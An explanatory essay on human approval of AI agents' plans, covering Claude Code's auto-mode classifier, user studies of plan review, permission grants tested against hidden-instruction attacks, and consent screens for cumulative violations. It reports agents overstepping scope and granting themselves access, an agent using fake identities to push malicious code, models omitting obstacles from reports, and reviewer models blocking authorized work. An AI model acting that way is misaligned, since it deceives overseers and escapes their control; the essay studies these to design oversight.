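The coding agent Claude Code now works this way for many users. Anthropic says that users tired of approving actions used to have two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its tools and is safe but needs new configuration for each new capability. Or they could turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. "Auto mode" is meant to fall between the two. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting many files at once, before the call runs.

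In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, and that users approved 97% of prompts under manual review. Anthropic also says that people on its Teams and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

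Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports a customer's own analysis, which found that the classifier had denied at least one action in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of those denials were right or how many harmful actions got through. Pochampally cites a benchmark, SteerBench-Work, in which models judging a proposed action held up authorized work far more often than they let unsafe work through. If that is typical, the main drawback of AI reviewers may be that they delay authorized work.

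AWS's warning about language models applies to AI reviewers too, since text that misleads the agent may also mislead a reviewer that reads it. Auto mode checks individual tool calls, so it could catch a payment to the wrong account, but it is not designed to assess whether the survey is worth $900.

Anthropic's Project Vend experiment, in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a shop, comes closer to one AI approving another's spending. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone, gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items. In the second, Anthropic put an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash above it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the CEO's job as setting business goals and approving strategies. In a message to Claudius, Seymour Cash required CEO approval for all financial decisions and ruled out any price with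 a margin below 50%.

The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Most of the requests could have been sensible, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the review was bad. But Anthropic had introduced the CEO, Seymour Cash, partly to curb this kind of generosity, and it also tripled the number of refunds. Customers who no longer got a discount could apparently get a refund instead. The fall in discounts is also hard to attribute to the reviews alone, since the CEO set firmer business goals at the same time. A standing limit on the total value of discounts, free items and refunds would have prevented one from replacing another, and ordinary code could have enforced it.

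## Whether people notice a bad plan

The survey plan lists subtask B as needing nothing, although its respondents need a questionnaire to answer. The mistake is easy to miss because the prices look reasonable, the budgets add up, and the four subtasks are in a sensible order. To notice it, an approver has to know how the gate uses the "Needs" column.

Plan approval is worth having only if approvers catch mistakes like this one often enough. Several experiments are relevant, but only one tested people on an AI agent's plans before the work started.

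### 248 people and six plans

In that experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people from the research platform Prolific six everyday tasks to do with an AI agent. People in a pilot study had rated three of the tasks as risky (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a TV repair), and the agent's plans for these all had flaws. Its plans for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan) were correct.

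The participants worked in four groups of about 60. One group left everything to the agent, one could edit the plan, one supervised the execution, and one did both. Editors could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Supervisors saw each action before it ran and could accept it, comment on it or choose a different one. Everyone earned a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

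Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 supervisors changed at least one action. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5. In the table, each range covers the two groups that edited plans, and the last four columns give the share of correct results.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | No involvement | Edited only | Supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
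| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing improved only the currency plan, and it significantly lowered the scores of the TV repair plan and all three correct plans. Plans that started at 5 could not improve, which explains part of this, but the TV repair plan had room to improve and still got worse. For the alarms, editing also led to significantly fewer correct results. An approver could introduce such errors by asking for changes, but not by only approving or denying a plan.

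He and colleagues also asked whether participants trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the plans were "convincingly wrong", because each had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

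Their measure is a little harsh because it counts trust in any plan scoring below 5 as a mistake. The original credit card plan led to the correct result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is the clearest failure because it never worked unless someone edited it, yet at least 80% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. The plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges. Someone who checked only whether the plan made sense would have found nothing wrong, much as with the "Needs" column in the survey. Even people who could split the step got the right result only 10% to 13% of the time.

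Supervising the execution helped more with the trip task. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervision raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, so most supervisors missed the error too. He et al. conclude that supervision brings more consistent benefits than editing plans, although the average differences between the four groups were not significant. Being involved also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

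The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Every task was simulated, so participants could not lose their own money, and they could not reject a plan outright. Current models would probably avoid the currency mistake, but the participants' readiness to trust a tidy plan may have changed less than the models have.

### Studies with newer agents

In recent experiments, people have mostly checked work that an agent has already done. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made an error that caused a check to fail, and sometimes made an error that passed all the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the errors that passed the checks while feeling highly confident, and some saw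 evidence of an error but misread it.

A staged plan resembles the silent case because nothing has run yet, so nothing can visibly fail. Software can supply some of the missing signals. If the gate required every subtask to list the documents it uses, it could flag that B uses a questionnaire A has not yet written, but this check would not reveal that 200 answers are too few.

A better display may not make people much better at spotting errors in a plan. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the usual long list of steps. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is roughly what a good staged plan should contain. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not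 meaningfully more accurate.

Experienced users also take shortcuts. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), some developers judged an agent's code by how good its plan seemed, because reading a plan is much easier than reviewing code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on the risk and their trust in the agent, but also on how tired they are and how much time they have.

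Microsoft tested Magentic-UI, the prototype in which user and agent edit a plan together, with language models acting as the users. Mozannar and colleagues report that help from these simulated users can make the agent more accurate on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. One type of simulated user was more capable than the agent, and the other was equally capable but had extra information about the task. The result shows that good advice helps the agent, but not how often a person would have good advice to give.

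### Pilots who had to consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, studied the same problem in aviation, using automation that may act only after the pilot agrees (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

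The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and so let the automation go ahead. They did worse under time pressure, and worse when the conflict came from faulty implementation than when it came from incompatible goals. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

That last result suggests a risk for plan approval. An approver who reads the survey plan will probably look for the things they asked for, such as a questionnaire, respondents and a report. They may be slower to notice something extra, such as a survey panel that also signs the company up for a monthly subscription. The pilots were trained professionals who knew the system, so expertise alone does not solve the problem. However, they had to fly the aircraft at the same time, whereas an approver can usually spend ten uninterrupted minutes reading a plan.

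### Where the "weakest part" claim comes from

On 31 October 2026, Mark Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, wrote in *Human oversight wears out the overseer* of growing evidence that the human who approves an agent's actions is "the weakest part of the design". He was summarising an article by Marek Kowalkiewicz, which relied on two sources.

In a report by Anthropic on its own workforce, the share of agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing instructions and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. This measures how much time oversight takes, but not whether the overseers miss anything.

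The other was *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi with no new experiment. It reviews decades of work on automation and argues that overseeing AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The argument concerns both approval fatigue and skill. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an "irony of automation": people who hand routine work to a machine lose the practice they need when it fails.

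Plan approval reduces the first problem by asking for one decision per job, but it does little about the second. If the marketing team stops running its own surveys, in a few years nobody there may remember that the questionnaire has to be written before respondents are recruited.

A month later, *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) described more direct evidence from a randomised study in npj Digital Medicine. In the study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, which the researchers made less reliable in steps, from 90% correct to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

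The physicians were still right more than half the time when the AI was always wrong, so they can't have been simply copying it. A common remedy, having physicians form their own view before they see the AI's answer, also failed. In the last block, physicians who did this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training, but it weakens the case for making approvers sketch their own plan before they read the AI manager's.

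People sometimes notice. Neely's *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer caught the attempt. The institute said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Neely concludes that approvers need information that does not come from the agent. For the survey, this could mean a link to the panel's own price list instead of the manager's summary of it.

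### What approval rates can show

Products record approvals automatically, so approval rates are much easier to get than experimental results. Anthropic's figure of 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code is the best known, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier one of 93%. It is tempting to treat such numbers as proof that nobody reads the prompts. But the rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on the care of the reviewer:

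approval rate = share good × chance of approving a good one + share bad × chance of approving a bad one

Three very different situations produce the same 97%.

| Situation | Good proposals | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, perfect reviewer | 97% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Any agent, reviewer who ignores the content | any share | 97% | 97% | 97% |
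| Poor agent, weak reviewer | 80% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a reviewer who caught all of them would have an approval rate just one percentage point lower than a reviewer who caught none.

To measure how carefully people review proposals, someone has to plant some that are known to be bad. Anthropic apparently did this before it changed Claude Code's default. According to the website Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is strong evidence against relying on people to approve individual actions, though the account is secondhand and the company that ran the tests sells the classifier.

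Hyrax also reports that users reject plans 39% of the time, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through single prompts by reflex. The rejection rate is encouraging for plan approval and shows that people react to plans, but it doesn't show that they read them carefully or reject the right ones. Users may reject a plan because seeing it changed their minds about what they wanted, or because current plans are often poor. In He and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the people who could edit plans did so, and the average plan still got slightly worse.

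Blockchain News, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings as they learn what Claude can do and want it to work more independently. The change may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked it enough to stay.

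A company could test its own approvers by occasionally adding a flawed plan to their queue and blocking any spending on it, even if they approve it. It would need many of these plans to estimate their detection rates precisely. An approver who catches 4 out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 8% to 42%.

### Wanting to approve

People often want to approve an agent's actions even when they have no complaint about the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five tasks, such as finding a payment deadline in a folder and emailing a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 students raised this as a concern, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask first, the students averaged 4.65 for the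 email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": the user regrets what the agent did without permission, even if the agent did it well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review.

The students' comments mostly suggest that the email's quality was not why they were unhappy, though it may have contributed, since the email had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks). Finding out which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes than the email, but the students did not mind the agent doing it alone, because they could check the answer before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues think the important difference is that an email reaches someone else and nobody can unsend it, but their tasks differed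 in too many ways to prove this.

On this evidence, the approver of the survey plan would care most about B, which sends money to strangers. Approval would give them the say they want, but the evidence doesn't show whether they would use it well, because the students rated how much they wanted a preview and never had to find a mistake in one.

### Judging the budgets

The approver has to know what more money would buy in each subtask to tell whether $90 for the analysis and $150 for the report is a good split. The budget column still looks like the easiest part of a plan to check, because everyone can read a price.

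Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, tested how well language models divide a budget. Their system asks a model to estimate, for each phase of a job, how quality rises with spending:

quality = a × (1 − e^(−b × spending))

Here *a* is the best quality the phase can reach, and *b* is how quickly it gets there. An ordinary algorithm then divides the money so that one more dollar would raise quality by the same amount in every phase that receives money.

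Suppose C and D matter equally, and each additional $30 closes half the remaining gap between a project's current result and its best possible one. With $90, C reaches 87.5% of its potential, and with $150, D reaches about 97%. Moving $30 from D to C would bring both to about 94%, so C would gain about six points and D would lose about three. The approver could not see that this move would improve the plan from the figures $90 and $150, because neither looks wrong.

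In tests on 150 programming tasks, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave each task half the money it would have spent without a limit. The algorithm's split kept 94.4% of the original quality, and the language model's own split kept 88.1%. With 80% of the money, the best figures were 98.1% and 94.3%. The model gave about half the money to refining the code and a quarter to writing it, whether the task was easy or hard. An approver who saw one such budget might find it sensible, and would have to compare several to notice that the model was not adapting to the task's difficulty.

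A simpler method also beat the model's split and came close to the algorithm. It divided the money in proportion to what each phase had cost in earlier runs without a limit. This suggests that an easy way to help approvers is to show them, next to each proposed budget, what similar subtasks cost last time.

The experiment is only a limited guide to the survey. The budgets were about a cent per task, and the main tests used GPT-4o, although two newer open models gave the same ranking. No human judged any of the budgets. ZEBRA also takes the total as given, so it can't help the approver decide whether the survey is worth $900.

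### The right to decide and the power to decide

An approver who can't judge the plan has formal authority but not real authority, a distinction Aghion and Tirole draw in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. A boss who knows too little to choose will usually accept a subordinate's recommendation, as long as it is better on average than doing nothing, which gives the subordinate real authority.

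In their model, the boss learns which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. If the boss knows, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate knows, the subordinate in effect chooses. If neither knows, no project goes ahead, because one picked blindly could be a disaster.

Suppose the approver works out the best survey plan 20% of the time and the manager 90% of the time. The approver then really decides 20% of the plans, and the manager decides 90% of the remaining 80%, or 72%. Nobody really decides the other 8%, because neither works out the best plan. The approval rate wouldn't show this, since the approver approves every plan.

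How much this matters depends on how often the two want the same thing. Let α be the chance that the manager's favourite plan is also the best one for the approver. Compared with an arrangement where the approver only advises and the manager has the last word, the right to decide raises the chance of getting the approver's best plan by:

E × e × (1 − α)

The right to decide makes a difference only when both sides are informed and they disagree. With α at 0.8, it is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 3.6 percentage points. If the approver worked out the best plan 60% of the time instead of 20%, it would be worth 10.8 points.

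So approving a plan without fully understanding it is often the best choice given what the approver knows, and need not be lazy. Aghion and Tirole list factors that give a subordinate more real authority, including an overloaded boss and an urgent decision. A better fallback, such as the small $300 survey, helps only if the approver knows enough to compare it with the $900 one.

In the model, closer supervision also has a drawback, because subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. It is not clear that a language model would plan less carefully because a human might overrule it, so a company may be able to inform its approvers better without this drawback.

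### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the overseer should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The overseer also has to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

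The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. It would not normally apply to an AI manager that plans a customer survey, but it could apply to one that assigned subtasks to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate work that way.

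These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

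## Whether an approved plan still governs the work once it starts

An approver can catch every mistake in the survey plan and still end up with a different survey from the one they approved. Circumstances may change after approval so that the plan no longer fits. A worker may interpret its subtask more broadly than the approver did. Or the workers may take steps that each look fine but add up to something the approver ruled out. The plan's digest doesn't help in any of these cases, because the text of the plan can stay the same.

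### A higher price for respondents

Suppose the survey panel raises its price from $3 to $3.40 per respondent after the human has approved the plan. Two hundred respondents now cost $680, but B has only $600. The manager could do one of three things:

- recruit 176 respondents for $598.40
- draw $80 from the $100 reserve and recruit all 200
- hold B and ask the approver

The original approval covers only the last of these, because line B of the plan is for 200 respondents at $3 each. Drawing on the reserve keeps the number of respondents but exceeds line B's budget. The plan would then cost $980, which is under the company's $1,000 limit but over the $900 the approver agreed to.

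Recruiting 176 people is a closer call, because the same panel would get no more money than planned, and for the same purpose. The loss of precision is also small. If the respondents are a random sample and about half say yes to a question, the margin of error grows from roughly 6.9 percentage points to 7.4. But the manager would be deciding for the approver that 176 answers are enough. If it had invited 200 people at $3 and only 176 had replied, the shortfall would have been a disappointing result of the approved plan rather than a change to it.

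The timing of the question to the approver also matters. If the price rises after B has paid 100 respondents, the other 100 cost $340, so B is $40 short. If the approver refuses and B stops there, the company has spent $300 on 100 answers, which may be too few for the analysis. Most approvers would pay the $40, and probably much more, to avoid that outcome, just as a bad fallback helped the school official in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The gate should therefore check the panel's price before the first payment.

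### Which changes need fresh consent

An approver who says yes prefers the plan to what would happen otherwise. A change needs fresh consent if it might have altered that answer. Software can't determine this, so the gate should be more cautious and hold any change that exposes the company to something the approver has not seen or that delivers less than the plan promised. Changes that only narrow the plan, such as a lower price from the same panel for the same 200 answers, can go ahead with a note in the record.

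| What changes | Example | Fresh consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | B's worker finds a cheaper panel | Yes, because the approver has not seen its terms |
| Total | B rises from $600 to $680 | Yes, even if the reserve could cover it |
| Purpose | The sales team uses the answers to decide whom to call | Yes |
| New subtask | Someone translates the questionnaire | Yes, even if savings elsewhere would pay for it |
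| New tool | C's worker gets access to the customer database | Yes, if the tool reaches new data, money or people |
| Deadline | The report arrives two days late | Only if it misses a date in the plan |
| Amount delivered | 176 answers instead of 200 | Yes, unless the plan sets a lower minimum |

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* applies a similar rule to a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks her company's AI assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard. Her confirmation covers only that request, so a different dashboard or level of access needs a new confirmation. The workflow also pauses if Emily stops working on that customer's account before she gets access, because she no longer has a reason to see the data, even though her request hasn't changed.

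The survey could run into the same problem, and no row of the table covers it. If the company drops the product the questions are about, the payee, price and deadline stay the same, so someone has to notice and cancel the plan.

### Amendments and tolerances

A rule this strict could turn plan approval into approval of individual actions. In a plan with 20 subtasks, each with a 30% chance of needing one amendment, the approver would get six extra requests on average. Each would arrive during the work and show a single change, and the approver would face the same risk of approval fatigue.

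One reply is that the human can approve tolerances along with the plan. For B, the manager might propose to pay the same panel up to $3.50 per respondent, draw up to $50 from the reserve, and recruit at least 170 people. B's worker could then recruit 191 people at $3.40 each, for $649.40, without asking, but it would have to ask if the price were $3.60. The gate can check these limits with ordinary code, much as the companies in a card payment check an order against constraints the user signed in advance.

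The combined tolerances need a cap. If every subtask may exceed its budget by 10%, the plan could cost $990, which is within the company's limit, but at 20% it could cost $1,080, which is over it. The gate also has to measure each change from the original plan. If it measured from the latest figure, two 10% rises would take B from $600 to $726, whereas a 10% tolerance on the original budget would keep B to $660.

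The wider the tolerance, the less the approver decides. A plan that says "B may spend up to $1,000 with any panel" is effectively a standing limit. Tolerances are therefore of little use in an open-ended investigation, because narrow ones would produce constant requests and wide ones would leave little to approve.

OpenAI gives developers similar advice for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should stop and ask if the scope changes significantly, if something blocks it, or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. By that standard, an AI manager should ask before paying respondents more than planned, because the company probably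 couldn't get the money back.

The guide also describes how the model can ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the survey, A's worker could finish the questionnaire while the question about B is unanswered. An amendment would then cause less delay, though the approver would still have to read it.

These prompts are only instructions, so the gate still has to enforce the tolerances. It also shouldn't rely on the manager to report problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A manager that does this might deliver 176 answers without mentioning the price.

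### When a worker goes beyond its subtask

"Recruit and pay 200 respondents" describes an outcome, and a worker could reach it in ways the approver never considered. If the panel is slow, B's worker might email the company's entire customer list. It could do this without bad intent and without exceeding the planned spending.

Biometric Update describes a similar case in a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

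Current agents do not always stay within their authorized scope, and OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly for that reason, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets hard. If that trade-off is real, a worker that is good at getting around a slow panel may also be more likely to exceed its instructions.

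Software can limit what such a worker can do. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each worker a grant of authority. Ordinary code outside the language model then checks whether the grant allows each action that moves data. A grant has seven parts, which might look like this for subtask C.

| Part of the grant | Subtask C |
|---|---|
| Holder | C's worker |
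| Purpose | Customer survey / analysis |
| Labels (kinds of data) | Survey answers |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit |
| Sinks (where data may go) | The folder that D's worker reads |
| Depth (further delegation allowed) | 0 |
| Revoked | No |

An action goes ahead only if the right worker proposes it, the grant is still active, and the purpose, data, operation and destination all fit the grant. The manager can narrow its own grant when passing authority to a worker but cannot widen it, so it could not give C's worker a destination that the manager's grant doesn't include.

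Revoking the manager's grant also revokes every grant below it. This matters when work waits in a queue, because a worker might otherwise start at midnight on a survey that the approver cancelled in the afternoon.

The stated purpose is a short text label. The software checks only that the worker's label falls under the manager's, not whether an action serves the survey. If C's worker decided to help by sending the answers to the sales team, DelegateGuard would stop it because the sales team is not a permitted destination, whatever purpose the worker claimed. But it would not stop ten extra analyses that nobody wanted. DelegateGuard also has no rule about amounts of money, so the plan still needs its budget ledger.

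### What the tests of DelegateGuard show

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks on five office workflows, using hidden instructions to try to make a worker leak data, pass on more authority than it had, or act after a cancellation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed the 45 matching legitimate actions. They present this result as a check that the code follows its specification, since any correct implementation would have passed.

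One small open model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and another did so in 44. In longer conversations with one of these models, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All 45 legitimate runs still finished their task with DelegateGuard in place. Stronger models might resist more of the attacks, but DelegateGuard's decision does not depend on whether the model resists.

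All nine leaks came from a code-review workflow in which the worker's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can prevent such leaks, because software that ignores a message's content and length has to treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret alike. For the survey, permission to publish the report would also allow respondents' names to be published in it.

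Checking the content can also block legitimate work. In a further test with 26 attacks, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret data prevented all leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations each blocked no legitimate tasks and allowed three leaks. But the plain list also allowed ten other violations that DelegateGuard stopped. In five, workers acted after a cancellation, and in the other five, workers sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

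The most relevant result for an approver is that 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded when the researchers made a grant too generous by adding one external destination for convenience, even though the software worked as designed. Their design therefore requires a user's confirmation or a company rule before any new external destination is added to a grant. This supports asking again about a new payee, but it also means a careless approval at the start can undo much of the protection later.

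### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A worker can stay within its grant and still help break a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A misleading note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

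Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as sending data to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Action approval is poorly suited to catching cumulative violations because it shows one request at a time. Plan approval shows the sequence in advance, but the files don't exist yet, so an approver who reads "send the report to the agency" can't know that the report's appendix will contain individual answers.

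Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent, by quoting the original restriction word for word.
2. Bind the review to the exact action, using the tool, file and recipient that the software recorded instead of the agent's description, and check again if they change.
3. Compose the consequence, by stating the combined effect of the action and its history in one place.
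4. Keep every claim checkable, by linking it to the recorded events and showing missing evidence as missing.

For the invoices, the screen shows the restriction, "summary totals only", at the top and the file's history beside the details of the pending transfer. A notice just above the buttons shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. This isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the notice with the restriction.

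A separate program supplies the history by recording what the agent's tools actually do and which files each new file came from. Each file's record includes the history of everything used to make it, so copying or renaming raw data can't remove it from the record.

### Eighty reviewers and four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, assigning 20 to each of four versions. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests, for a total of 960. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

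| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contained the same facts, so the difference between them comes from the arrangement. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the log. But the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often, so the true effect could be zero. The gain in comprehension is just as uncertain. The time saved, about five seconds, is slightly more certain, though it depends on the particular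 scenarios.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the simplest screen and the log, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. The log and the ledger each took at least twice as long to review as the simplest screen, and took noticeably more effort.

The ledger was inspired by the problem of cumulative violations, but it helped only slightly more with these than with local ones, reducing unsafe approvals by about nine points compared with about eight. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account.

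Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. Half of the requests were malicious, which probably made people more alert than they would be at work. Even so, people using the ledger approved about one unsafe request in four. Every statement about consequences in the study was correct. A confidently worded summary could mislead reviewers if the software got the history wrong, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

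### Blocking the last step automatically

The program behind the ledger can also act as a gate, which avoids relying on the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues tested it with two small open models, using 120 malicious runs per model in each setting. The models carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. The number of legitimate tasks they finished fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

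The gate needs a statement of what the user ruled out. In a separate set of scripted cases, the full system caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. The gate would have much the same problem with the current survey plan, which lists what the workers will do but not what they must not do. The approver could add a line such as "no individual answers leave the marketing team", and the gate could check the report against it before D's worker sends it.

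The tests assumed that the program had a nearly complete record of the agent's actions. When Hossain and colleagues hid part of that record, the program caught only 51 of the 80 violations. The program can return "unknown", and the gate in these tests blocked those cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing them to a human instead, with a note of what is missing. In the scripted cases, a human would have received eight questions in 240 checks.

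## What each arrangement costs and what it prevents

Reviewing a plan costs something even when the plan is good. The approver spends time reading, the work waits, and now and then the approver denies a plan that would have gone well. Plan approval pays when the losses it prevents exceed these costs:

p · q · L > c + (1 − p) · f · V

The values below are invented to illustrate the survey. The last column changes one value at a time and keeps the others fixed.

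| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the plan is bad | 0.1 | below 0.045 |
| q | Chance that the approver catches a bad plan | 0.6 | below 0.26 |
| L | Loss from a bad plan | $900 | below $392 |
| c | Cost of review and delay | $10 (ten minutes at $60 an hour) | above $40.50 |
| f | Chance that the approver denies a good plan | 0.05 | above 0.16 |
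| V | Value of a good plan | $300 | above $978 |

The review prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × $900 = $54 per plan. It costs an average of $10 + 0.9 × 0.05 × $300 = $23.50, so the company gains $30.50 per plan. With a perfect approver who cost nothing, as in the off-switch game, the company would gain $90.

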